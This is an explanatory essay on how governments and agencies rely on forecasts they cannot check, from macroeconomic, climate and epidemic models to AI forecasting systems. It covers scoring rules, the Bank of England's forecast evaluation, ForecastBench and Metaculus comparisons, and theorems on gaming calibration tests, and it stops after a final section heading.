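# How institutions use forecasts they cannot check, from economic models to AI

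## What makes a forecast hard to check

Governments, central banks and health agencies base many of their largest decisions on forecasts made by others. A finance minister sets a budget using an official outlook for growth and tax receipts, and a health ministry decides whether to close schools using an epidemiologist's projections. The people deciding seldom have the training, data or time to redo the calculations, so they act on the figures without checking how they were derived.

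Institutions have long used forecasts they cannot check. Jan Tinbergen built the first comprehensive model of a national economy, that of the Netherlands, in 1936 (Hendry, 2020, *A Short History of Macro-econometric Modelling*). AI systems now supply similar advice, often less formally. Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that Britain's defence ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information, so an official who copies a probability from an AI system into a briefing may well be the only person who checks it.

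Officials and journalists use "forecast", "projection" and "scenario" interchangeably. A *forecast* is a statement of how probable an outcome is, all things considered. A *projection* is what follows in a model if stated assumptions hold, whether or not anybody believes them. A *scenario* is one set of assumptions and its consequences, with no claim that it is the most likely. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) reports that the UK's Government Office for Science developed five scenarios for AI to explore plausible futures and make policy more robust, which is different from telling ministers what future to expect.

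Climate scientists distinguish projections from predictions. JRC's *Climate projection* reproduces the definition used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which a projection depends on a scenario of future emissions that may or may not come about. CPUC's *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms* uses the IPCC's wording to define a climate prediction as an attempt to estimate what the climate will actually do.

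Economists distinguish forecasts from projections less strictly than climate scientists do. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, a review commissioned by the Bank, former US Federal Reserve head Bernanke (2024) uses "conditional forecast" for what a climate scientist would call a projection. The Bank's own central forecast assumes that interest rates will follow the path implied by futures markets, which the committee publishing it may not expect. One of the best-known economic forecasts in Britain is therefore partly a projection. This makes it harder to check, because when inflation differs from the forecast, the forecaster canblame the failed assumption and may be right.

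### Five obstacles

A forecast of a 70% chance of rain tomorrow is easy to check because we learn the outcome within a day, the same question comes up hundreds of times a year, and the forecast doesn't affect the weather. Most advice to governments lacks at least one of these advantages.

A forecast can be hard to check because the outcome comes too late to help with the decision. In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander paid $8 to ask FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It answered 7% within five minutes. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* recounts, a rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (someone whose record in forecasting tournaments is among the most accurate) gave 5–10%. The agreement is some reassurance, but forecasters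 who read the same public sources can be wrong together. A donor considering a project to reduce infections has to decide now, 14 years before the forecasts can be checked against the outcome.

A forecast is hard to check when the event happens once or not at all. Alexander also asked for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. The second figure is more than double the first, but no outcome could show which was better, because both would look nearly right without a treaty and badly wrong with one. A weather service can check its 2% forecasts of rain by counting how many of those days were wet, but there is no similar set of cases for a US–China AI treaty.

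Often a forecast concerns the effect of a policy that may never be adopted. If a city asks what cutting its police budget would do to crime and then leaves the budget alone, it cannot score the forecast. If it makes the cut, it sees the crime rate that followed but not the rate it would otherwise have had. The wording of the question also matters, because a *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event given that another happens, while a *causal forecast* gives the difference an action would make compared with not taking it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example that the Democrats might win in 2026 because the economy is already bad, and the economy might stay bad in 2027. The conditional forecast "if they win, expect a bad economy" would then be accurate, but a voter could not use it to judge what effect a Democratic win would have. Researchers at the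 Forecasting Research Institute are trying to get round this with a strategy game, where, unlike in a real city, they can reload a saved position, change exactly one thing and play on.

Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome, and central banks count on this. One reason Bernanke gives for publishing forecasts is that good communication helps keep the public's inflation expectations stable. People who expect inflation to return to target are less likely to set off a spiral of wages and prices, so a forecast of 2% inflation helps bring about 2% inflation if people believe it. A warning can instead prevent the outcome it predicts, as when governments act on a projection of mass deaths such as the Imperial College report of March 2020. Computer scientists call both effects performative prediction. In both cases, how closely the forecast matches the outcome is no longer good evidence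 of how well the forecaster understood the situation.

A forecast is also hard to check when the reasoning behind it is too complex to follow. The 7% answer on respiratory infections came with 212 sources, more than most people deciding on a grant will read. The system also gave a short explanation, as is now common. For example, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) prints the reasoning of three AI systems next to the probabilities of experts and of an online crowd. But a readable explanation may not describe how the system reached its number. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that an AI agent can write a coherent chain of steps that does not support its conclusion. They add that this fault is particularly hard to spot in forecasting, because nobody yet knows the right answer.

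A *strategic forecast* is about a rare, large or distant matter that a major decision depends on. Such forecasts tend to have most of these difficulties at once.

### Where the numbers come from

The kind of forecaster affects how much of the reasoning behind a forecast a decision-maker could in principle follow. The main kinds differ a good deal in where they leave room for human judgment.

A macroeconomic model is a set of equations that a computer solves together, quarter by quarter. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces Britain's official budget forecasts, uses one that the Treasury first built in 1970. OBR's *The macroeconomic model* (2013) sorts the equations into three groups. Accounting identities are true by definition, such as GDP being the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net trade. Technical relationships are stylized assumptions, such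 as employees' pension contributions staying a constant share of wages. Behavioral equations describe economic behavior, and modelers estimate them from past data. In the equation for household consumption, fitted to data from 1972 to 2002, a 1% rise in real labor income raises spending by 0.12% in the first quarter, 0.65% by the ninth and 0.96% in the long run. The rise is gradual because households close about 13% of any gap between their spending and its usual relation to income each quarter. Other inputs, such as oil prices and interest rates, come from outside the model.

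That pull back towards the usual relation is also a weakness. Hendry blames it for decades of failed economic forecasts, because when the economy shifts abruptly to a new level, models of this type keep predicting a return to the old one. Forecasters therefore overrule the models. When an equation has recently missed, they must judge whether the error will persist, grow or fade, so two teams running the same model can produce very different forecasts. The ITEM Club, a forecasting group outside government, used the Treasury's model and regularly differed from the official forecast. The OBR has put its model code online, in a version dated October 2025, but cautions that judgments go into the model and that the model is not the ultimate source of the forecast. HM Treasury and OBR's *Memorandum of Understanding* calls those judgments the most important part. Someone who downloads the code therefore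 can't reproduce the forecast without also knowing the judgments.

A climate model uses physics to calculate how air, water and heat move through the atmosphere and oceans, which modelers divide into a grid of boxes, commonly around 100 kilometers across. The computer calculates the movement between neighboring boxes over a short step of time, then repeats the step through simulated decades. Clouds are much smaller than a box, so modelers replace them with simplified formulas, and they choose the uncertain numbers in those formulas partly so that the whole model reproduces known features of the climate. This tuning involves judgment. So do the emissions scenarios that modelers use, because emissions depend on politics and technology. The result is a projection, and it becomes a forecast only when somebody adds how likely each emissions path is. MacGillivray and Richards (2015) point out in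 *Approaches to evaluating model quality across different regime types* that observational data can themselves depend heavily on models, so testing a model against observations sometimes means comparing it with another model.

The simplest epidemic models sort a population of N people into those who can still catch the disease (S), those who have it (I) and those who have recovered. New infections per day are β × S × I / N, where β is the number of people one case would infect each day if nobody were immune. With β at 0.5 and an infectious period of five days, each early case infects 2.5 others, a figure called R0. Halving people's contacts lowers R0 to 1.25, which makes the wave of cases lower and longer. *Three questions to ask before using model outputs for decision support* (Grimm, Johnston and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of model to show why a model's purpose matters. The model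 can demonstrate what a lower R0 would do, but it cannot predict how far social distancing will lower R0. For that, modelers simulate individuals who move about and meet, and R0 results from their contacts. Models built for numerical precision add more detail and depend on case data, which are scarce when an outbreak begins. The largest judgment is usually how far frightened or locked-down people will cut their contacts.

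Current AI forecasters are built around a general-purpose language model, to which developers add instructions and search tools, and they need no equations for the economy or the virus. They now perform roughly as well as professional human forecasters, and the small difference reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) was not statistically significant. These systems start by breaking up the question. The system in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) splits it into a base probability and separate factors that raise or lower that probability. The system that the company Mantic describes in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* first collects research, then sets out different ways the event could happen, gives each a weight, and uses these to estimate the chance that it happens before the deadline. The agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured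 Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) alternates between searching and estimating, keeping a written summary of the evidence and a probability and updating both as it searches.

A single run of such a system is unstable, since it may miss a crucial article or use the wrong base rate. Developers therefore combine the forecasts from several runs, usually by averaging them. Any such combination of forecasts is called an *ensemble*. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found the plain average hard to beat. A language model asked to read all the separate forecasts and settle on a figure did worse than the average because it gave too much weight to outliers. A supervising agent improved the results by looking for points of disagreement and running new searches to resolve them. Language models also tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, so an event with a true chance of 85%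 may come out at 60%. A final step corrects for this by moving probabilities away from 50%. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 60% into 69% and 90% into 99%.

People still choose the news sources, the training questions and the strength of the final correction. They also word the question, deciding for example whether "halving colds" means fewer colds or fewer people who catch one. But the language model weighs each piece of evidence internally, and an AI forecaster has no equivalent of the OBR's committee of named members, which is responsible for every judgment in the OBR's forecast. Some developers are trying to reduce the hidden part. In *LEAP* (2026), the language model only interprets items of evidence one by one, and an explicit probability model that outsiders can inspect combines them.

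### Calibration without knowledge

Where outcomes do arrive, and in quantity, a decider can ignore the machinery and keep score. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A second property is *calibration*, which means that events given probability p happen in a share p of cases. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, even though it sounds like what a decision-maker should want.

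Suppose that 30 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who knows that overall rate and nothing else says 30% every time. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and they score

0.30 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.70 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21.

A better-informed forecaster says 90% for 25 of the events and 10% for the other 75. These forecasts are calibrated too, if nine in ten of the 25 happen and one in ten of the 75 (over two such batches, 45 events and 15, which keeps the total at 30 per hundred). In both groups the stated probability misses by 0.1 nine times in ten and by 0.9 once in ten, so the score is

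0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09.

The constant 30% forecast doesn't help someone choose which of the hundred events to prepare for. The 0.12 gap between the scores comes entirely from telling likely events from unlikely ones. It equals the average squared distance of the informed forecasts from the overall rate (0.25 × 0.6² + 0.75 × 0.2²). This is the reason for the aim that Xu and colleagues take from the statistical literature, which is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

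The constant forecaster is a simple case of an *uninformed forecaster*, which has no special knowledge but may still shape its reports to pass a test. A constant forecast can earn a surprising amount in real contests. Mantic tested its system on a scale where answering 50% to every question scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Answering 18.8% every time, the share of similar questions that resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, scores 22.3, while Mantic's specially trained model scored 45.8. The constant forecast thus earned almost half the points of a leading system, so a score means little until it is compared with what the base rate alone would have scored.

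### Trusted, contested and politicized advice

Officials *trust* a forecast when they act on it without demanding their own proof, and they can do this whether the forecast is good or bad. Grimm and colleagues note that models helped governments eradicate rabies, but also that people trusted models before the Atlantic cod fishery collapsed and before the 2008 financial crisis.

Advice is *contested* when informed people dispute its data, assumptions or framing and give reasons that others can examine. They can disagree in good faith because models contain value judgments, such as which harms to count, how much to discount the interests of later generations, and whether a false alarm is worse than a miss. MacGillivray and Richards argue that one type of regulator can accept a model as legitimate evidence, while another gives the same model less weight because it thinks the model frames the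 problem wrongly, and a third rejects it outright because it conflicts with the regulator's preferred ethical framework.

Advice is *politicized* when people shape, accept or reject it according to whose interests it serves. From outside, this can look just like a dispute over method. Alexander, whose own movement has put money and effort into a US–China AI treaty, rejected the 1% and 2.2% forecasts because he thought such an event lay outside the range where AI forecasters have proved themselves. That is a respectable argument, but he also admitted, with a candor critics seldom show, that it looked bad to reject the AI forecasters the first time they challenged his worldview. One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the critic would have raised the same objection to a forecast of 40%.

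### From quickly checked to never checked

Forecasts whose outcomes arrive less often leave more room for such disputes. The forecasts that governments rely on can be ordered roughly by this frequency, as follows.

| Forecast | When the outcome arrives | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, a day ahead | The next day | Very little |
| Inflation, up to three years ahead | One quarter to three years | Policy and expectations react to the forecast |
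| Epidemic | Weeks for next month's cases; never for an outbreak that a lockdown cut short | People and governments change their behavior |
| Climate, late this century | Decades | One planet, and an emissions path that may not come about |
| Strategic forecasts about AI | Years, decades or never | Usually all five obstacles |

Inflation forecasting has the best-developed review practices outside meteorology. British law requires the OBR to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year, according to the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report June 2026*. Even so, the record grows slowly. A central bank that forecasts every quarter has 40 forecasts after ten years, but these are far from 40 independent tests because a single shock causes errors in many of them. Bernanke found that the pandemic and the energy crisis had made forecasts by the Bank of England and its peers less accurate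 to a comparable degree, so it is hard to tell from the errors alone whose method was better.

Climate modelers can't wait decades to check a forecast, so they run their models over past decades and compare the results with what happened. They call this a hindcast. Other fields use the term *backtest* for testing a forecasting method on past events with known outcomes. This does test the model, but less strictly than future events would, because the people tuning it already knew what had happened.

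Strategic forecasts about AI mostly lack even a track record. The nearest thing to one comes from short-term questions about technical progress, which forecasters have answered badly. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI solved one in September. A 5% event should happen one time in twenty, so this miss alone proves little. But Alexander finds that such forecasts have underestimated the pace of progress every year, and Bernanke, writing about inflation, treats a long run of misses in one direction as a particularly strong sign that forecasters need to rethink their picture of the world. A question like the treaty will come up at most once, so it cannot produce a run of misses.

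## Testing a forecaster on its record

When the same kind of question comes up many times, an institution can test a forecaster before relying on it. Past forecasts alone aren't enough, because forecasters can leave out the bad ones or adjust their methods once they know what happened. A fair test has to be set up in advance to prevent both.

The institution first writes down each question, what would count as a "yes", by what date, and who decides. It also decides how to treat skipped questions, since a forecaster who skips the hard ones will otherwise look better than one who answers everything. Each forecast must use only information that existed on the forecast date. This is hard to ensure in economics because statisticians revise figures such as GDP for years, so today's figures for 2019 include information that nobody had at the time.

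The score should also reward honesty. Under a *proper* score, a forecaster gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes. For example, lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster that believes 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if it states 70%, but 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30 if it states 100%. In general, stating q while believing p raises the expected score by (q − p)². If the institution instead averaged the plain distance between forecast and outcome, stating 70% would give an expected score of 0.42 and stating 100% would give 0.30, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating.

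Finally, an institution needs to compare the forecaster's record with a simple benchmark, such as the base rate, on the same questions. This separates the forecaster's skill from the difficulty of the questions.

### The Bank of England's evaluation

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (January 2026) is a good model for testing a forecaster on its record. The Bank published it after the Bernanke review recommended that staff explain their errors. It covers forecasts from February 2015 to August 2025 for inflation, GDP growth, wage growth and unemployment, from the current quarter to three years ahead. Staff measured the typical error by squaring each error, averaging the squares and taking the square root. They scored only the central forecasts and left out the Bank's probability bands, so the report doesn't test whether the Bank judged the uncertainty of its forecasts correctly.

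For each quarter, staff worked out what three models would have predicted from the data available at the time. An autoregressive model predicts a variable only from its own last one or two values. A Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR) extrapolates 20 variables together. COMPASS is the Bank's main structural model of the economy, which staff ran without the judgments they normally add. The fourth benchmark was the average of outside forecasters' predictions, which the Bank had recorded at the time.

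The table shows each benchmark's typical error one year ahead, divided by the Bank's. A number above 1 means the Bank's forecasts were more accurate.

| Benchmark | Inflation | GDP growth | Wage growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| BVAR | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | – |
| COMPASS without judgment | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | – |
| Outside forecasters | 1.1 | 1.0 | – | 1.1 |

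The Bank of England concluded that none of the alternatives would have outperformed it over the decade. That is fair overall, but the simplest model beat the Bank on unemployment up to a year ahead, and for the current quarter its typical error was only 0.3 times the Bank's. Staff attribute this partly to the government's repeated changes to the end date of the pandemic furlough scheme, but they admit that the errors were large at other times too. Two and three years ahead, the Bank's inflation forecasts were about as accurate as those from a model that uses only past inflation, so the Bank's staff and judgment improved accuracy mainly at short range.

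The benchmarks also help explain the Bank's recent errors. Its typical error in forecasting inflation a year ahead rose from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 to 3.7 points in 2022–25. The benchmarks also became less accurate, so most of the increase came from a more turbulent economy rather than worse forecasting by the Bank.

Inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 points above the forecasts the Bank had made in mid-2021. To find out why, staff reran the August 2021 forecast with the energy prices that followed. Energy accounted for about 4 points of the peak error of 8.2. Higher export prices around the world accounted for nearly 1 point on the Bank's usual assumptions, and staff estimate that they added another 2 because firms passed on costs faster than usual. Interest rates offset part of the error by lowering inflation, since the Bank raised its rate by 5.15 points, not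 the 0.45 that financial markets had expected and the forecast had assumed.

This breakdown shows how far failed assumptions, rather than the forecaster, were to blame. They mostly explain the error at the 2022 peak, but not the errors that followed. Inflation two years ahead still exceeded the forecasts made between November 2021 and August 2022 by nearly 2 points on average, even though energy prices fell faster than those forecasts had assumed. Staff think they underestimated how far high inflation would feed into wages and then back into prices. They could find this gap in their understanding of the economy only because they had first removed the errors that came from the assumptions.

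One weakness is that the Bank calculated energy's share using a model whose treatment of energy it had improved after the shock. The version of COMPASS among the benchmarks has the same problem. Staff re-estimated its parameters quarter by quarter on real-time data, but they settled its design in 2025, when they knew that energy had mattered. The Bank's forecasts have been contested since the inflation surge, so outsiders have reason to check how much this changes the result, and they can do so because the Bank has published its code and data. In 2023 a House of Lords committee listed inadequate forecasting models among the reasons central banks had responded late.

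An agency could break down an AI forecaster's error in the same way, by giving the system the true gas price and asking the question again. But the agency would need to have kept the exact version of the model, its instructions and the articles the system found. A newer model's training data may include the outcome.

### Where AI forecasters stand

The main public test of AI forecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Each round has 500 questions about future events. Half are "dataset" questions, which software generates from templates and public data such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Developers may use any tools. Their systems join the main leaderboard 50 days after entering, when enough questions have resolved to give a stable ranking.

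The benchmark's organizers tested superforecasters only once, in July 2024, so the humans and today's AI systems have no questions in common. The organizers therefore adjust the Brier scores for difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) explains that on market questions they subtract the score that the market price would have earned, so a negative result means that the forecaster beat the market. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on questions where the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173.

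In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had caught up with the superforecasters. It named Cassi AI's system as the best AI system, with entries from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 41% of the time. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters. On dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of them in the preliminary ranking. The Institute also announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. On November 19 Alexander, who had recently talked to the Institute's researchers, was still citing the July result.

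Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a more direct comparison called FutureEval, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the organizers choose the bots by their scores on questions the professionals don't answer, so that lucky guesses in qualifying don't raise the bot team's score in the comparison. They also hide the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The professionals have three days for each question and can see and discuss one another's forecasts.

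The match score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to what actually happened. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots lost by 20 points, so the professionals typically gave the true outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did. In spring 2026 the bots lost by 1.25 points, and in the summer, Wilson reports, by 0.26, or about a quarter of one percent. Wilson's p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of around six points in either direction, so neither side can be far ahead.

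The best individual humans still have an edge over bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer season. Adding more bots didn't help, and a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points. But *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in August, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. De Neufville works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans.

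### Objections to the AI record

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the parity announcement, criticizes the human side of the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an obvious interest in the answer, but its complaint is reasonable. The superforecasters answered once, in 2024, working largely alone, whereas they normally discuss and update their forecasts. AI developers have had two years since then to improve their systems.

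The difficulty adjustment is a partial reply, which works if beating the market by a given margin is equally hard on both sets of questions. Dominus tested this and found that forecasters in general do better against the market when the market is unsure. But correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions moved their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The Metaculus match is a better reply because its human forecasters are up to date and can talk to each other. Good Judgment cited that match in July as proof that humans led by a large margin, but the 2026 seasons have made that argument out of date.

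A more serious objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. Every market question on ForecastBench comes with the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. In an earlier round, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that when a forecast from Cassi's system is far from the market price, a language model reviews the forecast and may adjust it. This step improved the system's Brier score by nearly 0.01.

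Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by simply using the market price as the forecast. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that. None did demonstrably better after Dominus allowed for some entries looking good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Other people had singled out both before Dominus ran the numbers, so it is reasonable to test them alone, and in that test both beat the price. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

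Copying the market price does little harm if a market exists, since an official can look up the price without paying for an AI system. It is a problem for questions that no market covers, which include most of those a ministry would ask. ForecastBench runs its own basic models with and without the market price. On its scale, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one that always answers 50% scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while repeating the price would have scored 70.9. These models can't search for news, so the result doesn't settle how a full system would do without a price. The benchmark's dataset questions are better evidence, because they have no market price and AI systems do best on them. But they mostly test whether a system can look up a data series and work out how often it moves by a given amount. An agency that wants to know whether a system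 can judge a coup or a trade war should test it on questions about those events, without giving it market prices.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test of forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system only matched the market, and wrote that it had relied on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. But the Fed makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test covered fewer than twenty, far too few to rank good forecasters.

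The last objection is that backtests give a developer a long record quickly, but the model may have access to the answer. It may have learned it in training, or a search may return an article that its publisher updated after the event. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't work. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which draws together 11 analyses by Metaculus, cites an experiment in which models told to pretend not to know the answer scored 52% differently from models that didn't know it.

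Several early claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters rested on backtests, which use questions whose outcomes are already known. In one, an AI system scored 0.0934 on 177 questions against 0.0952 for a human crowd (lower is better), but only after the researchers had recalibrated the AI's forecasts and not the crowd's. Without recalibration, the AI scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Alur and colleagues took more care. Their system scored 0.108 against 0.111 for superforecasters, and they found that 1.65% of search results leaked information from after the forecast date. If a system reads 20 results per question and leaks are spread evenly, about 28% of questions would have at least one leak. Leaks on a few of those questions could easily produce a gap of 0.003.

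Backtests can still be useful for development if the model's training data and search results all predate the event. Several systems that did well in backtests with strict cutoffs, including those from Alur and colleagues and from Mantic, later did well on live questions. Leakage can't explain the 2026 ForecastBench and Metaculus results, because nobody knew the answers when the systems made their forecasts. An agency should treat a vendor's backtest only as a reason to run a live trial.

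### How long a record has to be

In early 2026 Bastani and colleagues put the superforecasters' lead over the best AI systems at 0.017 on the Brier score. Suppose an agency wants to detect a difference of that size between two forecasters who answer the same questions. Their scores will differ by more on some questions than on others. Assume that these differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. Over n independent questions, the average difference then has a standard error of 0.15/√n. For the gap to equal two standard errors, the agency needs

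n = (2 × 0.15 / 0.017)² ≈ 311 questions.

At ten questions a year, reaching 311 questions takes 31 years. Even then, a forecaster who really is better by 0.017 will meet the threshold only about half the time, because luck is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. An 80% chance of meeting it requires about 630 questions.

The wait is longer when the same shocks affect many forecasts. If the score differences within a year have a correlation of 0.3, ten questions carry about as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and the wait grows from 31 years to 115. Since August 2021, only five of the Bank of England's three-year forecasts have reached their target dates, and the same surge in prices affected them all.

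Large differences show up much sooner. In the earlier example of 100 events, the informed forecaster led the constant one by 0.12. The score differences have a standard deviation of 0.25, so (2 × 0.25 / 0.12)² ≈ 17 questions are enough to detect that lead. Within two years, an agency can therefore identify a forecaster who adds almost nothing, but it can't rank the good ones. On Dominus's figures, Cassi's system is 0.0047 ahead of the superforecasters on market questions. With an assumed standard deviation of 0.15, confirming that lead would take about 4,000 questions that both had answered, and only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved. Because differences this small can't be confirmed with so few questions, an official choosing between two systems near the top of a leaderboard might as well choose on price.

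AI systems can answer hundreds of questions in a day, so a developer can build a long record within months. But the developer may replace the system just as fast. Bastani and colleagues found that the best model of October 2025 scored 0.015 better than a leading model from a year before, which is nearly as large as the gap that takes 31 years to detect. *FutureEval Spring Results* notes that bot makers could change their systems during the season. The record then reflects the developer's methods more than the particular system on sale today. An agency should ask which version produced the score, and rerun a fixed set of live questions whenever the version changes.

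The Metaculus questions resolve within months, so a system can build a record on them quickly. But a typical question asks how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and thousands of correct answers to questions like that don't justify trusting the system's forecast of what a new tariff would do. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts, which ask what would happen if something else did, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Newer systems are probably better at these, but the researchers Alexander spoke to still thought them weaker than top superforecasters.

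### Passing a test without knowledge

Asking more questions doesn't help if the test is easy to game. A series of theorems shows that an uninformed forecaster can pass a wide range of tests, no matter how long the record is.

The economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that some randomized forecasting method becomes calibrated in the long run whatever the weather does. In their setup, a forecaster states the chance of rain every day, and an opponent who knows the forecaster's method controls the weather and wants to make the forecasts look bad. If the method is predictable, the opponent wins by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. Foster and Vohra therefore let the forecaster randomize, and had the opponent choose the weather before seeing the day's random draw.

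Foster's later, simpler version of the proof shows how. The forecaster uses only a fixed list of probabilities, such as 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, and keeps track of how often it has rained after each. It uses no other information about the weather. If it has rained on about 35% of the days with a 35% forecast, it can safely say 35% again. If no number on the list is accurate in this way, there must be two neighbors, say 35% and 45%, where it has rained too often after the lower and too seldom after the higher. This is because it can't have rained too seldom after the lowest number on the list or too often after the highest, so the errors must switch direction somewhere in between. The forecaster then tosses a weighted coin to choose between the two. If it rains, a 45% forecast improves the record at 45%, while a 35% forecast worsens the record at 35%. If it stays dry, the reverse happens.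 The right weights make the expected gain and loss cancel out whatever the opponent does, and the average errors shrink as the days add up.

Alvaro Sandroni extended the result well beyond calibration in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (2003). He considered any test that runs for a finite time, uses the stated probabilities and the outcomes, and will very probably pass a forecaster who states the true probabilities. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass any such test with the same high probability. The argument treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who chooses how the weather works. If the opponent had to reveal that choice first, the forecaster could report the true probabilities and pass, say, 95% of the time. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that a forecaster who randomizes in the right way can pass just as often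 without learning the choice.

In *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008), Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni considered forecasters who provide a complete theory at the start, with a probability for every day after every possible history. They proved that an uninformed forecaster can still pass if the decision to fail it on a given date depends only on the outcomes and predictions up to that date. Some tests can catch such a forecaster, but they have to use its predictions about situations that haven't arisen. An agency that asks a human panel only for next quarter's inflation doesn't have those predictions, but it could easily get them from an AI system by asking what the system would forecast after an oil shock, a bank failure or a quiet year, and storing the answers.

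The theorems depend on the strong assumptions that the forecaster knows the test in advance and can randomize, and that the tester has no view about what kinds of process could be generating the outcomes. Lance Fortnow and Vohra showed in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2009) that for some tests, passing without knowledge would require solving problems too hard for any practical computer. The theorems also don't apply to some tests that compare two forecasters.

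The theorems also do not show that an uninformed forecaster can earn a *good score*. The rain forecaster above ends up calibrated, but if rain really falls at random on 30% of days, it will do no better than someone who always says 30%. The theorems cover tests that pass everyone who states the true probabilities, including an honest expert who says that nothing beyond the overall rate is knowable. If an agency instead requires forecasters to clearly beat the overall rate, it will reject that expert, but an uninformed forecaster will have no way to guarantee a pass. This trade-off is good for the agency because it can work out the overall rate itself. The practical danger is a vendor who advertises calibration and leaves out the comparison with the overall rate.

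### Weather services and AI models

Institutions have gone furthest in trusting AI in weather forecasting, where it was easiest to test. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, put an AI model into regular operation in February 2025. A version that produces a range of possible outcomes followed in July. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced its own AI models in December 2025.

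AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to turn into the next, rather than calculating the physics. Meteorologists can't follow their reasoning any better than an official can follow a language model's, but they adopted them because they could check the results every day. Daily rain forecasts for a single town produce 311 outcomes in less than a year. ECMWF ran its AI model experimentally alongside its physics-based one for more than a year and compared both with the actual weather. Meteorologists have long agreed on how to score forecasts and on simple benchmarks to compare them with, such as the usual weather for the time of year or a forecast that tomorrow will be like today.

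The same checks showed where the AI models fell short. When NOAA introduced its new model, it reported that the model predicted the tracks of tropical storms better than the older one at longer range, but their strength less well. Both agencies kept their physics-based models running. Forecasters therefore trusted the AI models' predictions but knew which ones were less reliable.

Even in weather forecasting, a good overall record can hide a weakness. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained several copies of an AI weather model and removed all storms of Category 3 or above from one copy's training data. When tested on real Category 5 storms, that copy could not forecast them accurately, although it forecast global weather in general about as accurately as the other copies did.

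## Judging forecasts that cannot be scored in time

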